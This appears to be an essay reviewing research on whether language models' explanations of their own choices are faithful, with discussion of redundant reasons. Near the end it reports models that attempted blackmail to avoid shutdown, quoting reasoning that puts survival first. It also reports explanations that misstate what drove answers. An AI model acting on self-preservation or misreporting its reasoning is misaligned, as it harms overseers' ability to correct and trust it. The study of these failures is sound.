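Checking only whether an answer changed can miss a factor that makes an answer much more likely without reversing it, so Matton and colleagues measure the size of each factor's effect. They use a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the *concepts* in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates. GPT-4o also rewrites the question several times, each time removing or replacing one concept and leaving the rest alone.

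The researchers collect 50 responses to each version. A concept's *causal effect* is the average distance between the model's answers to the original question and its answers to the rewritten ones. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model went from choosing each of two options half the time to choosing one 90% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

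The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts. It is high if the explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite the others. Because each question has few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

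The study tested three models on 30 questions from the social-bias task and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give the range that contains each score with 90% probability, according to the study's statistical model.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

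The ranges overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, but the results for individual questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing. But what they were doing had an effect of only 0.03, while their wealth, which the explanations never cited, had an effect of 0.64.

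When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, so it had declined to choose partly because the question mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues think safety training is the likely cause, since developers teach models to avoid harmful judgements about social groups. A search for planted hints would have missed this effect, because nobody had planted any.

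On this definition, an answer can have many reasons of different strengths. But the researchers change one concept at a time, so redundant concepts can appear to have almost no effect. One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic according to the notes, and she refuses meals and insists she is fat. All three models cited her eating disorder in every explanation, but removing the statement about anorexia had an effect of at most 0.04.

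This looks unfaithful, but the models could probably infer the eating disorder from the rest of the description. If so, they could still take it into account after the statement was removed, and "because she has an eating disorder" may have been a true explanation. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate the effects of correlated concepts. They suspect the same problem with a confused man, where the models often cited his mental state and a new drug although the method found little effect from either. They suggest that future work change related concepts together.

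Replacing a concept is less vulnerable to this problem than removing it, because the model can use the new value instead of inferring the old one. For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, since they found it hard to judge what a slightly different clinical value would mean.

Replacement would not help in the equal-weights case, where the seven merits are separate considerations rather than evidence of a single one. Changing any one of them has no effect on the decision, so each has a causal effect of zero. Whether the unit's explanation lists all seven or none, there are no differences in effect for it to match.

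### Asking for the weights

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose condos for imaginary agents with random weights for each attribute, then asked the models to report how heavily they were weighing each one. This setup allows a test that doesn't depend on whether any factor was needed.

To do this, they gave each model ten new pairs of options for each agent, told it to make the decision but write down only the weights, and averaged the ten reports. Each report came in a fresh conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The weights had not appeared in its training data either.

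The researchers compared the reports with the weights that best fitted the models' actual choices, because the models had not perfectly learned the weights the researchers intended. The reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The agents' weights were random, so an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and a model could not do well at this by guessing what most people want in a condo. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the agents' preferences. Those models' reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

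Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about agents that did not appear in training, for whom the models relied on their own assumptions about what the agent would want. For these agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

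This experiment is the most relevant one for choices that many factors determine together. The true reason here is a set of weights, and each attribute keeps its weight whether or not the attribute was needed for a particular choice. A report that the equal-weights unit gives every merit a weight of 1 would be correct whether the flat had five merits or nine.

But weights alone don't show what decided a particular choice. If an agent cares most about ceiling height and two condos have equally high ceilings, ceiling height makes no difference to the choice between them. A reader would have to multiply each weight by the difference between the condos on that attribute, then work out which attributes were enough to decide the choice.

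This calculation depends on the assumption that the model adds up weighted attributes. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights by fitting such a sum to the model's choices. If a model instead rejected every noisy condo and then compared the rest on floor area, the fitting method would still produce five weights. A self-report that matched those weights could score well while misdescribing how the model chose.

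The experiment also doesn't show how the models produced their reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that the models may have looked inward in some sense, or that learning to choose by certain weights may have had the side effect of making them describe themselves correctly. The researchers didn't test whether the models could accurately describe processes other than choosing between options with several attributes.

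### Predicting what the model would do next

Reporting the weight given to each feature suits choices between condos, but a model can also explain itself by stating a rule, such as "I reject anything above this rent". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tests whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

The observer is another language model, the *predictor*. It receives a question, the first model's answer, and a second question that differs slightly. It predicts how the first model will answer the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model the second question and check which predictions were right.

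If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 percentage points. But a predictor that is already right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the actual gain by the largest possible one:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

In this example, the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

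The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions required a yes-or-no prediction from a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The profiles in each pair came from real datasets and differed in one or two features. The normalised gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models. It also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

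Some explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest model and in about 6% to 9% for larger ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when it could have swerved into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

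An explanation might help a predictor just because it describes the task sensibly, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage is consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But it is small, since the replacements were about nine-tenths as useful.

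On this definition, the true reason is the rule that the model follows in nearby cases. The rule can be that any one of several factors is enough, so redundancy is not a problem in principle. Mayne and colleagues also change up to two features together, because changing one at a time misses interactions between features.

In the strong-and-weak case, the approved flat has one strong feature and five weak ones, so there are 21 ways to remove one or two features. The unit rejects the flat in only five of these cases, when it loses the strong feature and a weak one. Always predicting approval is therefore right 16 times. If the explanation is "it had the strong feature and at least one weak one", predicting rejection whenever this is no longer true is right 20 times, a normalised gain of 4/5. The only error comes when the strong feature alone is removed, because the five weak features are still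 enough for approval.

"It had all five weak features" is just as true, and those features would also have guaranteed approval. But a predictor that predicted rejection whenever any of them was missing would be right only 6 times out of 21, for a normalised gain of −200%. So this test scores one sufficient reason far higher than another, although nothing in the unit favours either. The complete reason would score 100%, because it states exactly when the unit approves a flat.

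The result depends on which nearby cases the researchers include. In the equal-weights case, the flat has seven merits and needs five, so the unit approves every flat that differs from it in one or two features. A predictor that always expects approval is never wrong about these flats, so no explanation can improve its accuracy. The explanation "five merits are enough" would do no better than "I approve every flat". To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove at least three merits together. Mayne and colleagues report that their general conclusions held when they varied the permitted number of changes, but the right number for a particular choice depends on how redundant its reasons are.

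A test based on prediction also can't distinguish the two networks that recommend flats. They make the same recommendations, so the explanation "only the flat's price produced the recommendation" would get the same score for both, although it is true of only one.

### Testing the tests

These methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew the true reason in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) try to arrange this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by giving models false facts. One version of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "No, she is a researcher" should be a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second.

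Zaman and Srivastava measured a faithfulness test's *diagnosticity*, which is how often it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. Guessing would score 0.50. They examined seven tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four kinds of task. In the main experiments, they planted the facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves.

No test was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. In the best test, researchers reword a model's reasoning and check whether its answer stays the same. This test scored above 0.50 in all eight comparisons, but significantly so in only five. Another test uses Shapley values to compare the input words that contributed most to the answer with those that contributed most to the explanation. Its version for explanations written after the answer scored 0.898 with Gemma but only 0.345 with Qwen on the same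 task.

The test that inserts random words scored 0.000 everywhere, probably because the scoring rule counts ties as failures. The test gives only a pass or a fail, and neither of the two prepared explanations is likely to mention a random word, so both would get the same result. An older form of the prediction test, which uses only the original question, scored between 0.005 and 0.077, probably for a similar reason. Both explanations support the answer "no", so neither helps a predictor more than the other.

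These low scores therefore show that the tests can't distinguish two rival reasons for the same answer, not that they prefer false explanations. Asking related questions, as Mayne and colleagues do, could help. The explanation "she is a lawyer" would lead a predictor to expect a yes to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", while "she is a researcher" would not. Graded scores also did better than pass or fail. In a test that cuts off a model's reasoning early, measuring the change in the answer's probability raised diagnosticity from 0.030 to 0.752 on the fact-checking task with Qwen.

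Zaman and Srivastava treat the fact they planted as the true reason for a model's answer, but it is clearly the reason only if the model had no other way to reach that answer. One of their tasks asks a model to complete "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to" with a country. Either of two relations is enough to give the right answer, France, because Paris is both its capital and a city there. To separate these relations, the researchers made one version of the model treat a different city as France's capital, so that only the second relation still held. An explanation about capitals is then false for that version. Both explanations could be faithful for the unaltered version, so it can't provide a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one to compare.

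The editing did not work well for the analogy task. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It nearly always was in the fact-checking task, but it was in fewer than half of the analogies, likely because the planted capitals conflicted with well-known facts. The true reason is therefore least certain in the only task with built-in redundancy.

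The table sets out the definitions and how each copes with redundant factors.

| Test | What counts as the true reason | Main result | When factors are redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted hints (Turpin and colleagues; Cheah and colleagues) | A but-for factor: adding it changes the answer | Training raised Phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664 on familiar types of question | A factor that was not needed counts as no reason |
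| Changed concepts (Matton and colleagues) | An effect size: how far changing one concept shifts the answers | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between effects and mentions | Effects shrink towards zero, so true explanations can look false |
| Reported weights (Plunkett and colleagues) | A weighting: how much each attribute counts across many choices | Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, rising to 0.74 and 0.75 with training | The weights stay the same, but do not identify what decided one choice |
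| Prediction (Mayne and colleagues) | A predictive rule: what the model would do in similar cases | Normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5% | The rule can include redundancy, if researchers change enough factors together |
| Planted facts (Zaman and Srivastava) | The fact that researchers gave the model | No test was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models | Researchers must remove one route to know which explanation is false |

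## Whether faithful self-explanation presupposes a single reason

Tests of faithfulness disagree most about choices that no single factor decided. A sceptic might say that in those cases there is nothing for the tests to find:

1. A self-explanation is faithful only if it names the reason for the choice, and unfaithful only if it names something else instead.
2. It can do either only if the choice had a determinate reason.
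3. The choices of distributed networks often have no determinate reason.
4. So their self-explanations are often neither faithful nor unfaithful.

This argument is a reconstruction from different writers' assumptions, not one writer's stated position. Without the second half of step 1, it would show only that the explanations are not faithful, and most people would then call them unfaithful. The stronger conclusion, that they are neither faithful nor unfaithful, treats "the reason" like "the king of France" in "The king of France is bald". Some philosophers hold that this sentence is neither true nor false, because France has no king.

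*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes close to step 1. It counts an explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches the model's "ur-explanation", the explanation contained in the model's own workings, and argues that the model has only one. But a single computation can involve several reasons. The equal-weights unit, for example, computes one sum, and seven merits of the flat contribute to it.

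### What an explanation can be faithful to

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. The explanation need not put every computation into words, and the definition doesn't mention a requirement that there be only one reason. "Each of these seven merits counted equally, and any five would have been enough" would therefore be a faithful explanation of the flat's approval.

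One of their criteria fits this case badly. They say that a step in the reasoning is irrelevant and should be left out if negating it would not change the answer. The unit does not need any particular one of the seven merits, so this criterion would remove all seven from an explanation that is supposed to be complete, unless researchers negated several together.

An explanation can also be faithful to a weighting, like the reports Plunkett and colleagues collected, or to a pattern in what the system would do in other cases, as Mayne and colleagues propose. An explanation that describes a pattern needs to state the range of inputs it covers. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no explanation simpler than the model stays faithful under every distribution of inputs. For example, "It approves quiet flats" might be accurate in a city where nearly every quiet flat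 has five merits, but wrong elsewhere.

Some claims about other cases do not require the stated reason for a choice to be the only one. Rastogi (2026) tested one such claim in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asking language models to choose among several candidates and to say what a rejected one lacked. One model said it had ruled out a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice. Across 387 items in one version of the experiment, the missing fact changed choices more than the irrelevant sentence did, but the difference was not statistically significant in the other two versions.

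Step 1 is more plausible when an explanation itself singles out a reason, as in "age was the main factor". In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match clients with financial advisers and rank the three client features that had influenced them most. They then measured how often changing a feature changed the choice (necessity), and how often the choice stayed the same when that feature was kept and the client's other features were hidden (sufficiency). The cited features ranked quite differently on the two measures, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35. If both are acceptable ways to measure influence, many claims about the main factor have no settled truth value, and the sceptic is right about those claims.

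### Six statements about one approval

Most explanations claim less than that, so it helps to grade specific statements. Suppose the flat in the equal-weights case is quiet, and a balcony is one of the two merits it lacks. Suppose also that the unit has a tenth input, with a weight of zero, for whether the front door is green, and that the door is green.

| The unit approved the flat… | Verdict | Why |
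|---|---|---|
| only because it is quiet | False | Six other merits added just as much, and quietness alone was not enough |
| partly because it is quiet | True | Quietness added 1 to the sum and belongs to 15 of the 21 smallest sets that were enough |
| because of these five merits | Unsettled | The five were enough, but they were not the only merits that counted |
| because it has at least five of these seven merits | True | This is the complete reason |
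| because it has a balcony | False | It has no balcony |
| because its door is green | False | The colour of the door added nothing and could not change the decision |

The but-for test gets clear cases such as Suzy's broken bottle wrong. This weakens the objection that the second verdict is mistaken because the unit would have approved the flat even if it were noisy, since that objection relies on the test.

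Comparing this flat with one that the unit rejects does not support the first statement, because every rejected flat differs from this one in at least three features.

Only the third statement fits the sceptic's conclusion, and a few more words would settle whether it is true. It is true if it means "these five were enough" and false if it means "only these five counted".

Three of the six statements are false on every acceptable reading, although no single feature was the reason for the approval. An explanation can therefore be determinately false even if no rival explanation is uniquely true, so Step 2 is wrong. Similarly, someone who says that three grains make a heap is mistaken, even if no particular grain turns a pile into a heap.

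Researchers have found false explanations of this kind in real models. GPT-5.2, for example, professed a rule against taking active measures but broke it when the men and women in the dilemma changed places. Mayne and colleagues saw similar behaviour from Claude Opus 4.5 on the same dilemma. We don't need to know everything that influenced either model's first answer to tell that it wasn't simply following a rule against acting.

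Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that models sometimes answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time. They offer preliminary evidence that the models are biased towards yes or towards no. Even if that explanation is wrong, a stable view about which thing is bigger could not have produced both answers.

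An explanation can also be partly true. Barez and colleagues treat Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 as an example of a latent shortcut, a kind of failure they call "lossy, not false". That seems too generous. Claude did omit its rough estimate, but it also falsely claimed to have carried a 1. It was right that the 6 and the 9 mattered. A single verdict on the whole explanation would miss these differences.

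### How often choices lack a determinate reason

Step 3 is the claim that networks often have no determinate reason for their choices. Nobody has measured how often this is true, and the cases researchers have traced differ widely. There is good evidence that Claude had one reason for asking about the pregnant patient's vision.

Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the task. When models matched clients with advisers, the three features a model cited averaged 0.584 in necessity, and the three strongest features it did not cite averaged 0.561. A model could therefore have cited three other features with almost equal justification, although the comparison somewhat favours the uncited features because the researchers picked them for their high scores and based each score on only three trials. When models rated how risky a prompt was, at least one uncited feature was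 more necessary than the weakest cited one in 25.8% of cases, compared with 57.6% in the adviser task. The rate was lower partly because each prompt had only three or four risky features to choose from.

The adviser task also shows that a choice can have determinate reasons without having a single reason. Changing the top-ranked feature to a very different value changed the model's choice of adviser about 73% of the time, and changing the strongest uncited feature did so about 70%. These features often passed the but-for test, unlike the merits of the equal-weights flat. The choices had several reasons, so an explanation that listed three of them could be true but incomplete.

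### Can writing the reasons down settle the matter?

Could the reasoning that many language models write before they answer give a choice a determinate reason that it would otherwise have lacked?

A network's choice could in principle rest on a single reason. Imagine a system with two stages. The first reads a flat's description and writes one line about it. The second receives only that line and decides whether to approve the flat. If the line is "It is quiet" and the second stage approves the flat because of it, then that stage acted on only one merit, quietness, even if the flat has six others. There may still be no single reason why the first stage wrote about the quiet and not the light.

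Unlike this system, ordinary language models still have access to the whole prompt when they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and models often fail.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing a model's written reasoning before its final answer changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with incorrect reasoning had a larger effect. On a task about spotting anachronisms, it changed more than half of every model's answers, even though reasoning improved accuracy least on that task. So the models usually did not need the text to reach their answers, but the text could still change those answers. When the text and the model's internal processing support the same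 answer, each may be enough to produce it, and writing out the reasoning would then add to the overdetermination.

A model may make some decisions before it writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a software tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Pushing this activity towards the opposite decision reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

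Other results suggest that the early part of the reasoning matters more than the rest. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) found that models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before they stop reasoning, often in one step. What they write after that doesn't change the answer's probability. Stopping the models at this point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on their performance.

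How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with the task. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced a model's internal activity at the positions of its written reasoning with activity from a run without reasoning. The replacement had almost no specific effect on questions about common misconceptions, but it tended to matter more for arithmetic problems that needed longer calculations. The researchers warn that a weak effect does not prove that the model did not use its reasoning, because the model may already have copied the information elsewhere.

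Even if a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, it may not depend on any one sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer was effective, and for each question they selected a piece of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model progressively more of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any particular sentence.

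Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and say that it may be hard to find a single lie in it. The hint clearly influenced the answer, so it would be false to say that it made no difference. But it worked through many small choices about what to write, and no single sentence may have been the reason for the answer. Written reasoning can therefore contain many weak factors of its own, though researchers can at least read and edit them.

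### What differing explanations show

If a model explains the same choice several times, its explanations may differ, which can look like evidence that the choice had no determinate reason.

When a model gives different reasons on repeated attempts, often only the wording has changed. Pawar and colleagues asked models more than once for their top three features. In the adviser task, about 93% of the positions in their lists changed between attempts when the models used their own words, but only about 24% changed when they chose from a fixed list of names.

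Explanations that differ in substance can all be true. If the equal-weights unit could talk and gave seven explanations, each naming a different merit, all seven would be true if each named its merit as one of the unit's reasons, and all would be false if each named it as the *only* reason. We need to know what each explanation claims before we can tell whether two of them conflict.

Some explanations of a choice are also better than others. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compared five explanations of each answer with estimates of how much each input word had contributed to that answer. The gaps between the best and worst explanations were large. In one example, their rank correlations with these estimates were 0.25 and 0.08. Such scores depend on how the contributions are estimated, but they don't support the idea that every explanation is equally good.

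*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, where results vary with factors such as random seeds, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. Repeated sampling can show that a model's reports are unstable, but to show that there is no fact to report, researchers would need evidence that the rival explanations fit equally well.

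If a model reasons before it answers, sampling it again may also produce a new decision with a different reason. Macar and colleagues argue that researchers cannot understand a model's behaviour from one piece of reasoning and should study the range of reasoning it might have produced. They tested four models that had attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down and had written sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers resampled until such statements no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and the rates of blackmail and other responses hardly changed.

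This is good evidence that the models could attempt blackmail without stating a wish to survive. Such a wish may still have played a part in any particular run, because removing one of several sufficient motives would also have had little effect. Sampling shows what a model tends to do, but the reason for one choice may differ from the usual reason.

### The case for judging usefulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, and that researchers should also ask whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps people make better decisions. They do not argue that networks lack determinate reasons.

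They give three grounds for doubting that self-explanations are faithful. Models have no access to the process that produced their answers, asking for an explanation can change the answer, and models may produce misleading justifications because they flatter users or make things up. For the first, they rely on Sarkar (2024), who points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that generating an explanation is just another run of the model.

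Their objection to the tests concerns three assumptions, which they take from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer.
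- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. But a model may rely on what it already knows, and can still judge the sentiment of a text after researchers remove every word that expresses it.

These are real problems for many tests, but a defender of faithfulness can reply that flaws in measurement do not show that there is nothing to measure. Researchers can sample a model many times, measure how much its answers vary under trivial changes, and change several factors together. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for variation across samples and under trivial changes. They also leave out tests based on predicting a model's behaviour, which they regard as rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility. Mayne and colleagues use a test of this kind, and theirs does not assume that factors contribute independently.

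The argument about access is weaker than it looks. An explanation can be faithful however the model produces it, and the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained reported the weights they gave to different attributes with some accuracy. The explanation may come from a separate run, but that run uses the same network, so the parameters that shaped the choice can also shape the explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues write that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they do not offer usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness. If they are right, people need a way to tell which explanations are faithful, and giving up on the tests would leave them without one. The paper's position therefore depends on better tests.

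An explanation need not be faithful to be useful if the reader can check it as an argument. In one example, a model lists the evidence for and against several diagnoses and a doctor decides. The doctor needs the evidence to be correct and relevant, but may not care what led the model to list it. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* similarly argues that preferring explanations people can understand is broadly right, even if a fuller account faithful to the network's computation does not support them. But an applicant who suspects that a model rejected her because of her age needs to know what the model acted on, and a good argument for rejecting her would not tell her that.

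### Does the argument apply to people?

People also give false explanations of their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who asked people why they preferred one item to another. Their reasons were plausible but did not reflect how they had decided.

If human brains also store many beliefs in shared connections, the sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to networks. A woman who says she left her job because of the pay would often be neither right nor wrong about her reason. Sarkar's point would apply too, because explaining a past choice is a further act of the same brain.

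An explanation of a choice can be wrong even if the choice had no single reason. If someone picks one of two identical cups and says she chose it because it was better made, she is mistaken, whether her choice came from habit, the cup's position, or a dozen slight influences. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations were wrong, and that finding would be hard to make sense of if much of what people tell each other about their reasons had no truth value.

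Rejecting step 2 for both people and networks is more reasonable. If both of Ruth's motives moved her to tell her friend the truth, "I did it only because it was my duty" is false, but "duty was part of it" is true. Whether duty was the main reason may be unsettled. By the same standard, some parts of a network's explanation can be true while others are false or unsettled.

A researcher can give a model the same prompt again with one detail changed, and the model will have no memory of its earlier answer. Researchers generally can't do this with a person, who would remember the first answer. It may therefore be easier to find out whether a network's explanation is false than whether a person's is, even when several reasons contributed to each choice.
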